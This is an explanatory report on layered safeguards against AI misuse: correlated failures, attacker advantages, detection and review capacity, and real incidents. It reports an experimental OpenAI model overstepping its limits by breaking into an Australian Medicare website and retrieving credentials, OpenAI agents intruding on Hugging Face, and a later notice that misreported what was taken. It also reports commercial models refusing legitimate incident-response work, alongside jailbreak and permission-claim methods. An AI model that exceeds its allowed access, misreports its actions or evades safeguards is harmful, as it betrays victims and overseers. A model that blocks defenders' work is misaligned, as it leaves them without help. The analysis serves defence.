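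Suppose each of two layers misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent (r = 0), both layers miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks. If r = 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.0475, and the total is about 2.6%, more than ten times as high. The second layer then stops slightly less than half of the attacks that get past the first, compared with 95% when the misses are independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the independent rate, to about 0.7%. If r = 1, both layers miss the same 5% of attacks, so the second stops none that get past the first.

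The formula assumes that both layers see the same input. In a real product the layers often run in sequence, and one may change what the next one sees. An attacker can also write a different prompt for each defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore measured three quantities:

- **Behaviour-level co-vulnerability** is the extent to which an attacker can obtain the same kinds of harmful help past two safeguards, using prompts designed separately for each.
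- **Prompt-level co-failure** is the extent to which two safeguards miss the same prompts. This is the correlation r in the formula.
- **Assembled-stack residual** is the share of attacks that succeed when all the safeguards run together.

Their study, from August 2026, tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training. They chose a weak model because they could compare the safeguards' failures only if the attacks often succeeded. The most capable safeguard was a guard model, a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. Two probes checked Vicuna's internal activity for signs of harm, and two filters checked for unusual text. A standing instruction encouraged Vicuna to refuse. The seventh safeguard, an aggregator, ran slightly altered copies of each prompt and returned an answer from the majority.

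The main attack was an automated search that was given the identity of the safeguard it faced and improved its prompts over 30 rounds. The researchers ran it three times for each safeguard on 100 harmful requests, and a separate AI model graded the answers. When the grader judged the same answer twice, its verdicts on whether the attack had succeeded differed in 4.7% of cases. This inconsistency is too small to explain the large differences in the results, but it makes the small ones uncertain.

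Two safeguards can appear to share a weakness because a model gives some kinds of harmful help more readily than others. To measure this effect, the researchers repeatedly ran the attack against Vicuna with no safeguards and found an average correlation of 0.62 between the successes of two runs. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and the researchers could not distinguish any pair from this baseline. After they controlled for how readily the undefended model gave each kind of help, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The safeguards did not fail independently, but most of the overlap in their failures came from differences between the harmful requests. The researchers could not attribute the overlap to a weakness shared by any particular pair.

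Correlations between safeguards' failures on individual prompts were easy to misread. The researchers ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. The failures of one text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. The other text filter blocked 7 and the other probe 30, so four of the seven safeguards did almost nothing against this attack. The guard model blocked 786. The researchers recommend including the undefended model in every such comparison to show whether a safeguard changes the result at all.

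They also attacked the safeguards together, on Vicuna and on Llama-2, a model of similar size that refuses more readily. The table compares the results with a prediction based on the individual tests. The prediction counts a request as a success only if the attack beat every safeguard separately.

| Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded | Predicted from individual tests | Best single safeguard |
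|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, all seven | 2.3% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna, six without the guard model | 57.3% | 47.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama-2, all seven | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Llama-2, six without the guard model | 6.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% |

With all seven safeguards in place, the guard model stopped so many attacks that the study could not determine whether the other six added anything. Without the guard model, the prediction was too optimistic on both models. The other six together did somewhat better than the best one alone on Vicuna, but not on Llama-2. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

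The extra layers also blocked more harmless requests. Vicuna on its own refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused a total of 60 different requests from this set, and together they refused 83. The combination refused 23 requests that every safeguard had allowed when tested alone. It also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests. A provider that adds layers to catch more attacks can therefore face the same trade-off as one that lowers a classifier's threshold.

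### Choosing layers

Layers that work in different ways do not necessarily complement each other. The text filters, probes and standing instruction in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study used different methods, but none of them noticeably reduced the success of the main attack on Vicuna. The value of a new layer depends on how many attacks it stops that would otherwise have succeeded.

A high block rate is not enough to show that a defense prevents many successful attacks. On Llama-2, one of the probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely reduced the number of successful attacks, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but more of those would have worked.

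The best layer against one attack may also be much weaker against another. The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the main attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model read Vicuna's replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack tried about one-thirtieth as many prompts, yet 19% of its attempts got past the guard model. One text filter stopped none of the main attack's fluent prompts but blocked every prompt from an older attack that adds a string of odd text to the request. A provider that tested against only one of these attacks could easily have kept the wrong layer.

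A layer's effectiveness also depends on the model it protects. On the same prompts, the aggregator reduced the success rate on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama-2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. A provider that upgrades its main model therefore needs to test its layers again, even if it has not changed them.

Tests of individual layers can identify those that do nothing, but only a test of the whole system shows how many attacks succeed and how many legitimate requests it blocks. This study's exact figures are unlikely to apply to current commercial systems, because it used two small, older models and single-prompt attacks. All seven safeguards also worked on the prompt or the model's response, so layers that rely on other information may overlap less. For example, a disguise that fools a text classifier does not change which files an agent has permission to open.

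## What does the attacker know that the defender does not?

An attacker knows who is attacking, when, and by which route, but a provider has to design its safety layers before it knows any of this. The attacker can also learn a good deal about those layers. Security researchers call this an informational advantage. Providers also have information of their own, mainly about what happens across all their accounts.

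### What attackers know

Attackers know how they plan to use an answer, while the provider has to infer it. They can easily give a false reason, and the provider can seldom check it. In spring 2026 the security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Spokesman-Review. LayerX told Anthropic about the loophole, but it was still open weeks later. Professional testers make the same claim truthfully, and knowing about the loophole did not help Anthropic tell them from attackers. The article notes that closing it could also stop companies from defending their networks.

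Attackers also choose when and where to strike. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses this advantage for conventional cyberattacks. A criminal who wants a ransom can pick the hospital or school with the worst defences and wait until someone publishes a new software flaw. Once inside, the criminal can do whatever proves easiest, while the defender has to guard against everything. Someone who wants forbidden help from an AI system can similarly choose the provider, model, language and route, so a provider's weakest combination matters more than its average.

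An attacker with a fixed aim has less choice. Someone who wants one particular company's files has to get past the agent that company uses. A deadline also limits when the attacker can act, for example if a cyberattack has to coincide with a ground invasion.

Refusals also give attackers information. An attacker who is notified that a classifier has blocked a request learns which layer to work on. Honest users need the same notice to know why a weaker model is answering. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, argue that attackers can repeat or adjust a failed attack with minimal consequences, whereas a single missed attack can compromise an entire defence. This applies best to attackers who talk to the model directly, since those who use prompt injection often get no feedback.

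Much of what attackers need to know about the layers is public. Providers publish safety reports that describe their classifiers and the harms they cover, and customers and outside researchers use these reports to judge the product. An attacker can compare the reports with the system's actual behaviour. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, a former head of offensive hacking at the US National Security Agency, as saying that a network's owners knew which technologies they had meant to use, but his team knew "the technologies that are actually in use in that network". An AI provider has the same problem if one route to its model lacks a classifier that the documentation mentions.

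Finally, an attacker can keep a discovery private. Some people share jailbreaks online, but others hoard them so that companies can't block them first, as The Spokesman-Review reports. A provider can search for the same weaknesses, but even a much larger search may miss some. Lohn imagines a defender's AI that finds and fixes a million likely weaknesses and an attacker's AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the defender has a 99.9% chance of having fixed each of the attacker's thousand, independently of the others, the chance that at least one still works is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

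If the defender's stronger AI finds every flaw that the attacker's weaker one finds, the attacker has nothing left to exploit. Guo and colleagues hypothesize, however, that randomness in AI searches will lead attackers and defenders to different flaws.

### What defenders know

An attacker sees only their own attempts, while the provider sees everyone's and can compare them. If a hundred accounts send variations of one unusual request, the provider can look for a common source. Lohn counts defenders' ability to observe their own networks as an advantage, and adds that, unlike intruders, they don't have to hide what they are doing. Anthropic used this kind of monitoring to discover that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

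When someone reports a jailbreak, the provider can search its stored logs for earlier uses, but an attacker can evade this search by waiting. If the provider keeps logs for 30 days and an attacker finds a jailbreak but waits two months to use it, the logs showing how they found it will have been deleted.

Attackers can see when a request is blocked, but they can't see whether anyone is analyzing the logs. A user who gets a forbidden answer doesn't know whether an investigator will later read the exchange, or how many more attempts they can make before the account is banned. If the provider bans the account immediately, the attacker learns which attempt gave them away. Delaying the ban reveals less but allows more attempts in the meantime.

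A provider can also change a hosted system without notice, so a jailbreak that worked yesterday may fail today. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to resist newly discovered jailbreaks. The developer collects jailbreaks from its output classifiers, from the internet and from people who report them for a reward. It also buys them on black markets if the price is low enough for a novice attacker to pay, and so learns some of what only attackers knew. Frequent changes carry risks for customers, though. Lohn cites a 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike that crashed computers and grounded airlines.

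A common argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once, while defenders have to succeed every time. Lohn lists this argument alongside the opposing one, that attackers must get past every defence. Both can be true, because an attacker needs only one successful campaign, but that campaign has to beat every layer. Each failed campaign may also expose the attacker's methods. Defenders can share what they learn from a failed attack, whereas attackers who share a technique risk revealing it to defenders.

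These advantages depend on controlling the running system, so a developer loses them when other people run copies of an open-weight model. Even on a hosted system, they help only if someone acts on the evidence, but companies have a lot of traffic to watch and are wary of banning legitimate users.

### Does secrecy help?

A provider could try to reduce what attackers know by publishing less about its safeguards. Security researchers have long distrusted this approach, which they call "security by obscurity". In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

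This standard is harder to meet for an AI classifier than for a cipher. A cipher's design can be public because its users keep a short key secret and can replace it, but a classifier has no such key. Someone who knows exactly how a classifier scores requests can search for a harmful one that scores just below the threshold, so keeping these details secret makes an attack harder.

Secrecy can also drive away the people who would have reported the weakness. Park and Park (2026) give a mathematical version of this argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, hackers choose which systems to search for flaws. "Good" hackers report what they find so that the owner can fix it, and "bad" hackers exploit it or sell it. Both groups are equally skilled on average, but the bad hackers tend to gain more from being first to find a flaw. Hackers must spend resources to examine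 a closed system but not an open one.

Suppose a flaw is worth $10,000 to a good hacker and $100,000 to a bad one, and each has a 10% chance of finding it first. Their expected gains are $1,000 and $10,000. If secrecy makes the system cost $3,000 to examine, only the bad hacker still has a financial reason to examine it. A system becomes less attractive as more hackers examine it, but Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, the first to find a flaw is still more likely to be a bad hacker in a closed system than in an open one. They argue that the number needed is realistic. If five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 0.7%.

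The proof depends on assumptions about incentives, and Park and Park do not test it on real systems. It requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems for free. If every hacker has to pay even a little, the result may not hold, although Park and Park believe open systems are still safer in practice.

Jailbreaks fit the model imperfectly, because repairing one may leave similar ones working. Researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing their requests in poetic language, and one of the researchers told The New York Times that nearly any other style could work too. If so, a report that leads a provider to block one style protects users less than a report that leads it to repair a software flaw.

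Openness in Park and Park's sense includes publishing documentation, promising not to sue good-faith researchers, and paying for their reports. A company can do the last two without publishing its classifiers' thresholds. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) likewise objects to secrecy only when it is the main protection, and does not ask companies to disclose every detail.

How long a secret lasts depends on whether an attacker can test guesses about it. Attackers can work out much of a live filter's behaviour by seeing which requests it blocks, so hiding its rules mainly delays them. The delay is useful if the provider changes the rules before the attackers finish. The patterns that investigators look for in stored logs are easier to keep secret, because attackers get no immediate response to learn from. Providers have less reason to hide which kinds of harm their safeguards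 cover, because an attacker can find the gaps with a few requests, and outside researchers need to know what the provider intended to cover before they can report a gap.

### Success before detection

A simple model shows how detection limits an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the provider catches it with probability d and closes the account. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. The chance that a given attempt succeeds is p, the chance that it gets the attacker caught is (1 − p)d, and anything else leaves them where they started. The chance of succeeding before being caught is therefore

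S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If p is 0.1% and d is 1%, S is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9%. An attacker with ten fresh accounts fails only if all ten fail, so the chance of success rises to 1 − (1 − S)¹⁰, or about 61%. The table shows this and three other cases. Its last column gives the average number of accounts an attacker with an unlimited supply would lose before succeeding.

| Success per attempt (p) | Detection per failure (d) | Success with one account | Success with ten accounts | Average accounts lost before success |
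|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 61% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 1 |

Detecting ten times as many failed attempts protects the system about as well as making successful attempts ten times rarer. A provider that can't block more jailbreaks can therefore still make progress by detecting more of the failed ones. With no detection, a patient attacker eventually succeeds, after an average of 1,000 attempts if each has a 0.1% chance of success.

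These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the provider cannot link the accounts. If it can link them and closes all ten when it catches one, the attacker's chance falls from 61% back to 9%. Identity checks, payment details and similar requests across accounts could help the provider link them.

Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from refusals. Someone who starts at p = 0.1% and raises it to 1% moves from the first row of the table to the last, where even a single account gives a 50% chance.

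Failures can also have a common cause, which lowers the chance of success. Suppose the average success rate is 0.1% because one attacker in ten has a method that works 1% of the time and the other nine have methods that never work. Extra accounts help only the attackers whose method sometimes works. With ten accounts, those attackers almost certainly succeed and the rest still fail, so the group's overall success rate is about 10%, not 61%.

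The model also assumes that the provider closes the account immediately. If the provider analyzes logs later and the attacker makes another 500 attempts before the ban, the chance of success with one account rises from 9% to about 45%. The speed of the provider's response therefore matters as well as the share of attacks it detects.

One forbidden answer may not be enough for a harmful project. An attacker who needs two separate, equally hard successes from the same account has a chance of S², or about 0.8%, of getting both. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because the method that produced the first answer will also produce the second.

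Replacing a banned account takes time and money, and Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the time separately. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the testers tell them when the system would have banned them and add a time penalty. To set the penalty, a second red team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks. If replacing an account takes five hours, an attacker in the first row of the table spends about 50 hours on replacements before succeeding. With 10% detection, this rises to about 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks. Whether that deters attackers depends on how much time they are willing to spend, which Clymer and colleagues would estimate partly by surveying experts.

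The values of p and d in these examples are invented. In practice, d is hard to measure because a provider's logs do not mark the attacks it missed. Authorized testers can estimate d by making a known number of attempts and counting how many the monitoring catches.

### Do attackers have a structural advantage?

Security researchers disagree about whether AI favours attackers. They mainly debate its use in breaking into or defending computer systems, so their conclusions apply only indirectly to attacks on an AI system's own safety layers.

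Guo and colleagues predict that AI will help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They reviewed research and reports of real use, and recorded how far AI had spread at each stage of attack and defence. For example, they found that researchers had used AI to write repairs, but found no demonstrated use of it in deploying them. They base the prediction itself on arguments about incentives. Defenders need reliable tools, but attackers can tolerate unreliable ones because an attack that fails against one system may succeed against another. Defensive tools can also help attackers, and repairs take time to reach users, an average of 471 days in hospital systems. They think the balance may shift towards defenders in the longer term, as AI helps defenders build more secure software.

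Lohn collected nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's from earlier work, then considered how better AI might affect each. For instance, AI could help attackers seize an opportunity as soon as it appears, but defenders may gain more from responding faster because attackers are already fast. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and reaches no overall verdict, and he did not measure how often either side wins.

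Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, compared attack and defence by running 23 matches between two AI teams on a hacking competition platform. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's, which had the same vulnerabilities. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. With two teams per match, there were 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

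| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attack: gained initial access to the opponent's computer | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a vulnerability and kept services fully available | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both and kept the opponent out | 15.2% |

Defenders did significantly better than attackers when patching one vulnerability counted as a successful defence. Under the two stricter definitions, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near parity and as evidence that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage.

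The sample is too small to establish that the two sides were equal. Under the strictest definition of defence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3.6-point lead for defenders to a 29.7-point lead for attackers. The result also depends on how a successful attack is defined. Initial access is only the first stage, and only one of the 46 teams gained full control of the opponent's computer. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and later models are much more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.

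The matches also removed most of the informational advantage that attackers have outside a competition. The defending agents knew when the attack would come and had full administrator access to their computer, while the attacking agents started with only a network address. Attackers could not choose a weaker target or wait for a better moment, so the near parity in this experiment is compatible with the argument that such choices help attackers in practice.

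The provider of a hosted AI model can repair its safety layers for all users at once, so the delays that Guo and colleagues describe in hospitals matter much less there. But attackers can still choose when to attack and keep what they discover secret. Balassone and colleagues suggest adding realistic obstacles to future contests, such as patches that take effect in stages. To test the attackers' informational advantage as well, the organisers would have to let them choose among several targets, save discoveries for later matches and attack without warning.

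## What makes a defence less ready than its design assumes?

A well-designed defence can still miss an attack if nobody reads the alert in time or somebody has switched off a protection. Readiness is how well a defence can detect and respond to attacks at a given moment, as opposed to how its designers meant it to perform. It changes from day to day, mostly with the number of alerts and people on duty.

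Where human reviewers check a monitor's alerts, a rough measure of readiness is the chance of catching a malicious conversation on a given day:

chance of catching it = chance that the monitor flags it × chance that someone reviews the alert in time × chance that the reviewer recognises it

Testing the monitor alone measures only how often it flags malicious conversations. Using that detection rate in a calculation like the earlier one about lost accounts would make attackers look easier to catch than they are.

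### Alert volume

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, so it produces 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Fewer than 1% of the alerts are real because harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to 1.

If a reviewer can handle 200 alerts a day, the provider needs about 50 reviewers on duty every day. That means employing about 70 who each work five days a week, plus cover for holidays and illness. In an eight-hour shift, each alert gets 2.4 minutes, which may be enough to read a short chat but not to compare one account's requests over several months.

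The table shows what happens when fewer people are on duty, assuming that reviewers pick alerts at random and recognise 90% of the real ones.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of alerts reviewed that day | Malicious conversations confirmed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99% | 85 |
| 30 | 59% | 51 |
| 10 | 20% | 17 |

The monitor performs equally well in all three rows. With 30 reviewers, the backlog also grows by about 4,100 alerts a day. Reviewing the most suspicious alerts first would reduce the losses if the monitor's scores are good enough to rank them.

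A less sensitive monitor can lead to more confirmed attacks when reviewers are scarce. Suppose the provider raises the threshold, so that the monitor catches only 80% of malicious conversations but its false-positive rate falls to 0.01%. It then produces 80 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, which six reviewers can handle. A team of ten would confirm 72 malicious conversations a day, compared with 17 at the original threshold. A team of 50 would do better with the original threshold, confirming 85. The best threshold therefore depends on how many reviewers are working, so one chosen for a full team may be wrong on a Sunday, when fewer are working.

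Providers can also reduce the load by combining related alerts into one case. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, did this in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model separates security signals from daily noise, and that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion.

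### Fatigue and misplaced trust

With 50 reviewers on duty, each sees 200 alerts a day, about two of them real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assumes that reviewers tire as cases pile up and shows in a simulation that, under that assumption, escalating fewer routine cases keeps them reliable.

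Reviewers can also trust an automated system too much or too little. *Position* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) reviews research on how people rely on AI advice. People trust a system more as its predictions become more accurate, and after a run of correct answers they check it less, so they can miss a serious error. A few conspicuous errors, however, make people reluctant to use the system. Reviewers may therefore learn to ignore a monitor that raises mostly false alarms, or to accept an AI assistant's verdicts unchecked after it has sorted alerts correctly for weeks.

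The research that Fan and colleagues reviewed suggests that people under tight deadlines tend to follow an AI's suggestions, whereas people with more time verify them and make more accurate decisions. People who are confident in their own judgement also defer less to the AI, and they tend to be most confident in fields they know well. A reviewer with no training in biology may therefore be more inclined than a biologist to accept an automated verdict on a biology request.

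Fan and colleagues offer only indirect evidence about people who review alerts for AI misuse, because many of their examples come from driving and medicine and their own experiment simulates human trust. Direct evidence is scarce. In a list of 9,275 papers on attacks against AI, published from 2021 to 2025, they found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors.

A provider can plant known attacks to test its reviewers as well as its monitoring. Comparing the share of these attacks that reviewers catch at the start of a shift with the share they catch at the end would show whether they tire. To test whether reviewers trust the automated system too much, the provider could include cases that the system has judged wrongly and see how often reviewers overrule it.

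### Nights and weekends

Attacks often come when few defenders are at work. The security company Sophos (2026) found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, outside business hours. Sophos's report covered 661 cases from 70 countries that the company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026).

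A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of all hours outside business hours, so attackers who struck at random would launch about 76% of their ransomware then, not far below the 88% that Sophos found. On these figures, ransomware is still about 2.3 times as likely to arrive in a given hour outside business hours as in one within them. Sophos sells monitoring services and counted only its own cases. Its figures also concern attacks on company networks, and misuse of AI systems may follow a different pattern. A provider with users around the world receives requests all night, and an attacker in another time zone may strike during the provider's night without planning to.

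Defenders may have only a few hours to respond. According to Sophos, intruders need 3.4 hours to reach a company's Active Directory server, which manages its user accounts. Someone who breaks in during the evening could get there long before the day shift arrives. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

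Such paging works only if serious alerts are rare. The more sensitive monitor described above would produce more than 3,000 alerts during an eight-hour night, too many to wake a colleague for each one. The provider first has to reduce false alerts or rank all alerts well enough to pick out the few that cannot wait until morning.

Outside reports of jailbreaks also arrive at all hours, and Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it was creating a team to monitor its main channels for them around the clock. It was also opening a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

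In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. Transfers can raise readiness faster than hiring, but the other teams lose those people. The work continues after launch, since an attacker can wait until the extra staff have returned to their old jobs.

### Protections switched off for research

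Developers sometimes deliberately run a model without some of its safeguards, which may be because they want to know what it can do without them or because they are still training it. The missing safeguards matter more if the model can reach systems outside the company.

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model's task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. After having trouble finding the figures, the model gained non-public access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with statistics about Australia's health insurance scheme. It ran commands there and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found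 no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and for the company's handling of the incident.

OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and now gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. A model can read a stored copy but cannot use it to run commands on the original website's server. According to IT-Online, OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged staff for urgent review. The company could test that claim by trying similar actions against a copy of the website.

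Switching off one safety layer is safer when another takes its place. Before an experiment begins, a developer can decide which barrier will contain the model while its usual safeguards are off, who will watch it, and when the safeguards will go back on.

### Delay in the Medicare case

Nobody stopped the Medicare access while it was happening, and the website stayed online for another 88 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November 2026. The dates below are in Australian time.

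| What was happening | Dates in 2026 | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the access | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told the government | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email lay unread | 10 to 11 September | 36 hours |
| The agency checked the report and then took the website offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

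OpenAI has a switch that cuts off a model within 35 seconds, but it helps only once someone knows there is a reason to use it. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, though the company may have found it somewhat earlier. It found the access while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had been slow to notice that attack as well. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The attack had ended on 13 July, but OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July.

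OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking a finding first can prevent a false alarm, but the website stayed online with the flaw during that time, and anyone else could have found it. Even after the long check, the notice was not fully accurate. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the material retrieved. A provisional warning in August would have let the agency start repairs while OpenAI kept investigating.

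OpenAI has a separate procedure for telling the public about incidents. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the company puts incidents affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Delaying publication can protect a victim whose system still has a flaw, but warning that victim privately doesn't carry the same risk.

The email went to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, takes cybersecurity tips from the public. It arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning, and the agency's security team saw it during a daily check at 2.12 on Friday afternoon. According to Tom's Hardware, the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that the inbox also attracted hoaxes. Staff therefore had to pick out the rare serious message from many others, as with the monitor that produced 10,000 false alerts.

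After the weekend, the agency began to check whether the flaw was real, and analysts at its security centre worked on the report through Monday night. The agency confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, with help from its penetration testers, and took the website offline at six that evening. The security centre already operated around the clock and had people on duty when the email arrived, but they were not watching that inbox. Information Age reports that news of the incident did not reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September.

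AI companies and governments could avoid much of this delay by agreeing in advance on a direct contact who is available at any hour. They can rehearse by sending a test report at an awkward time, such as early on a Saturday, and measuring how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to take a system offline. A rehearsal on a weekday afternoon would probably not have revealed the weekend pause in the Medicare case.

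### Short data retention

OpenAI could discover the Medicare access after about 54 days because it had kept records of its training and evaluation runs.

Other organisations keep some logs for much less time. Sophos reports that cases with logs missing because of short retention doubled in a year. The main cause was firewalls, devices that filter network traffic, which by default kept logs for seven days or, in some cases, only 24 hours. Intruders spent a median of three days in a network. If defenders discover a break-in after three days, a 24-hour log no longer covers it, and they have only about four more days to copy the records from a seven-day log.

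The victim also needs its own records of what happened. On 18 September, three months after the access, Services Australia was still reviewing its logs to check whether the model had done more than OpenAI's email described. An organisation that kept only a week of logs would have had to rely on OpenAI's account, which turned out to be wrong about the credentials.

Keeping records for longer is an obvious remedy, and for a firewall it may only require changing a default setting. For an AI provider, it also means storing more of its customers' private conversations. The provider could compromise by deleting most conversations on schedule but keeping alerts and the activity around them for longer, but it would still lose any harmful conversation its monitor missed. It should therefore base how long it keeps full records on how late it tends to discover incidents, which it can learn only by recording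 the delay each time.

### Safeguards that hinder defenders

Safety layers can also slow the response to an attack. To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which included real attack commands and malicious code. It first sent this material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face puts it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

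Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log within the company. Hugging Face does not consider the episode an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model before an attack so that they can use it immediately.

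The underlying problem is dual use. Milner and Weinberger, who both work for the security company Echo, argue in *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don’t have* that safeguards should consider who is asking, which system they are working on and what authority they have. They accept that a provider cannot take claims of authorization at face value, like the one that worked on Claude in LayerX's test.

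Providers can verify defenders in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI do through their programmes for trusted users. A security team that applies only after an intrusion may lose time waiting for approval. A local model avoids the wait but needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain it. Milner and Weinberger point out that the supporting software also needs vetting, because a flaw in it could create another security problem during the emergency.

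A team can test either arrangement by giving the model the full log of an old attack and asking for a timeline. Harmless sample questions would not be enough, because safeguards are most likely to block requests that contain real attack code.

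## What have real attacks and incidents shown?

Testers choose their attacks and know which cases are harmful, but an attack outside a test becomes known only if a provider, a victim or an outside researcher discovers it. Known cases are therefore better evidence of how safety layers fail than of how often they fail.

### Claims of permission

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of how attackers use AI models. The evidence came from the attackers' own computers, where programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's prompts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers had accidentally exposed such logs online. The hackers had mostly used closed models, whose developers do not publish the parameters.

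Talos found that users usually just claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. It found no elaborate jailbreaks. Some users said they owned the computers involved, and others said they were taking part in a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. The models often accepted these claims without proof. Some attackers also split a project across several sessions, or stored a general authorization where the model would read it every time, so they didn't have to repeat the claim.

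Refusal training failed in these cases. Logs from an attacker's computer can't show whether the provider's monitoring worked, because they contain the conversation but not any later alert or ban.

A model could also have good reason to be suspicious and still comply. One operator was building a system to send messages to tens of millions of email addresses and record which ones still worked. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service named in the messages, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the service, the model accepted this and suggested an innocent reason why the data sets were named after other companies. The operator had elsewhere described the same data as other companies' audiences, so a monitor that could read the whole history might have noticed the contradiction.

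Other refusals came too late. A user with little programming knowledge asked for a tool that floods a network with traffic, supposedly to test their own defences. The model objected repeatedly once the conversation suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but it had already supplied the basic tool.

Talos concludes that the models' safeguards accomplished little even when they activated, but its own examples are more mixed. One operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for flaws in apps on the messaging service Telegram, then gave up and switched to an "uncensored" model. With that model's help, the operator copied a database of more than 1,300 users from at least one app. The first model's refusals delayed the attacker but did not prevent the attack, because a less restricted model was available.

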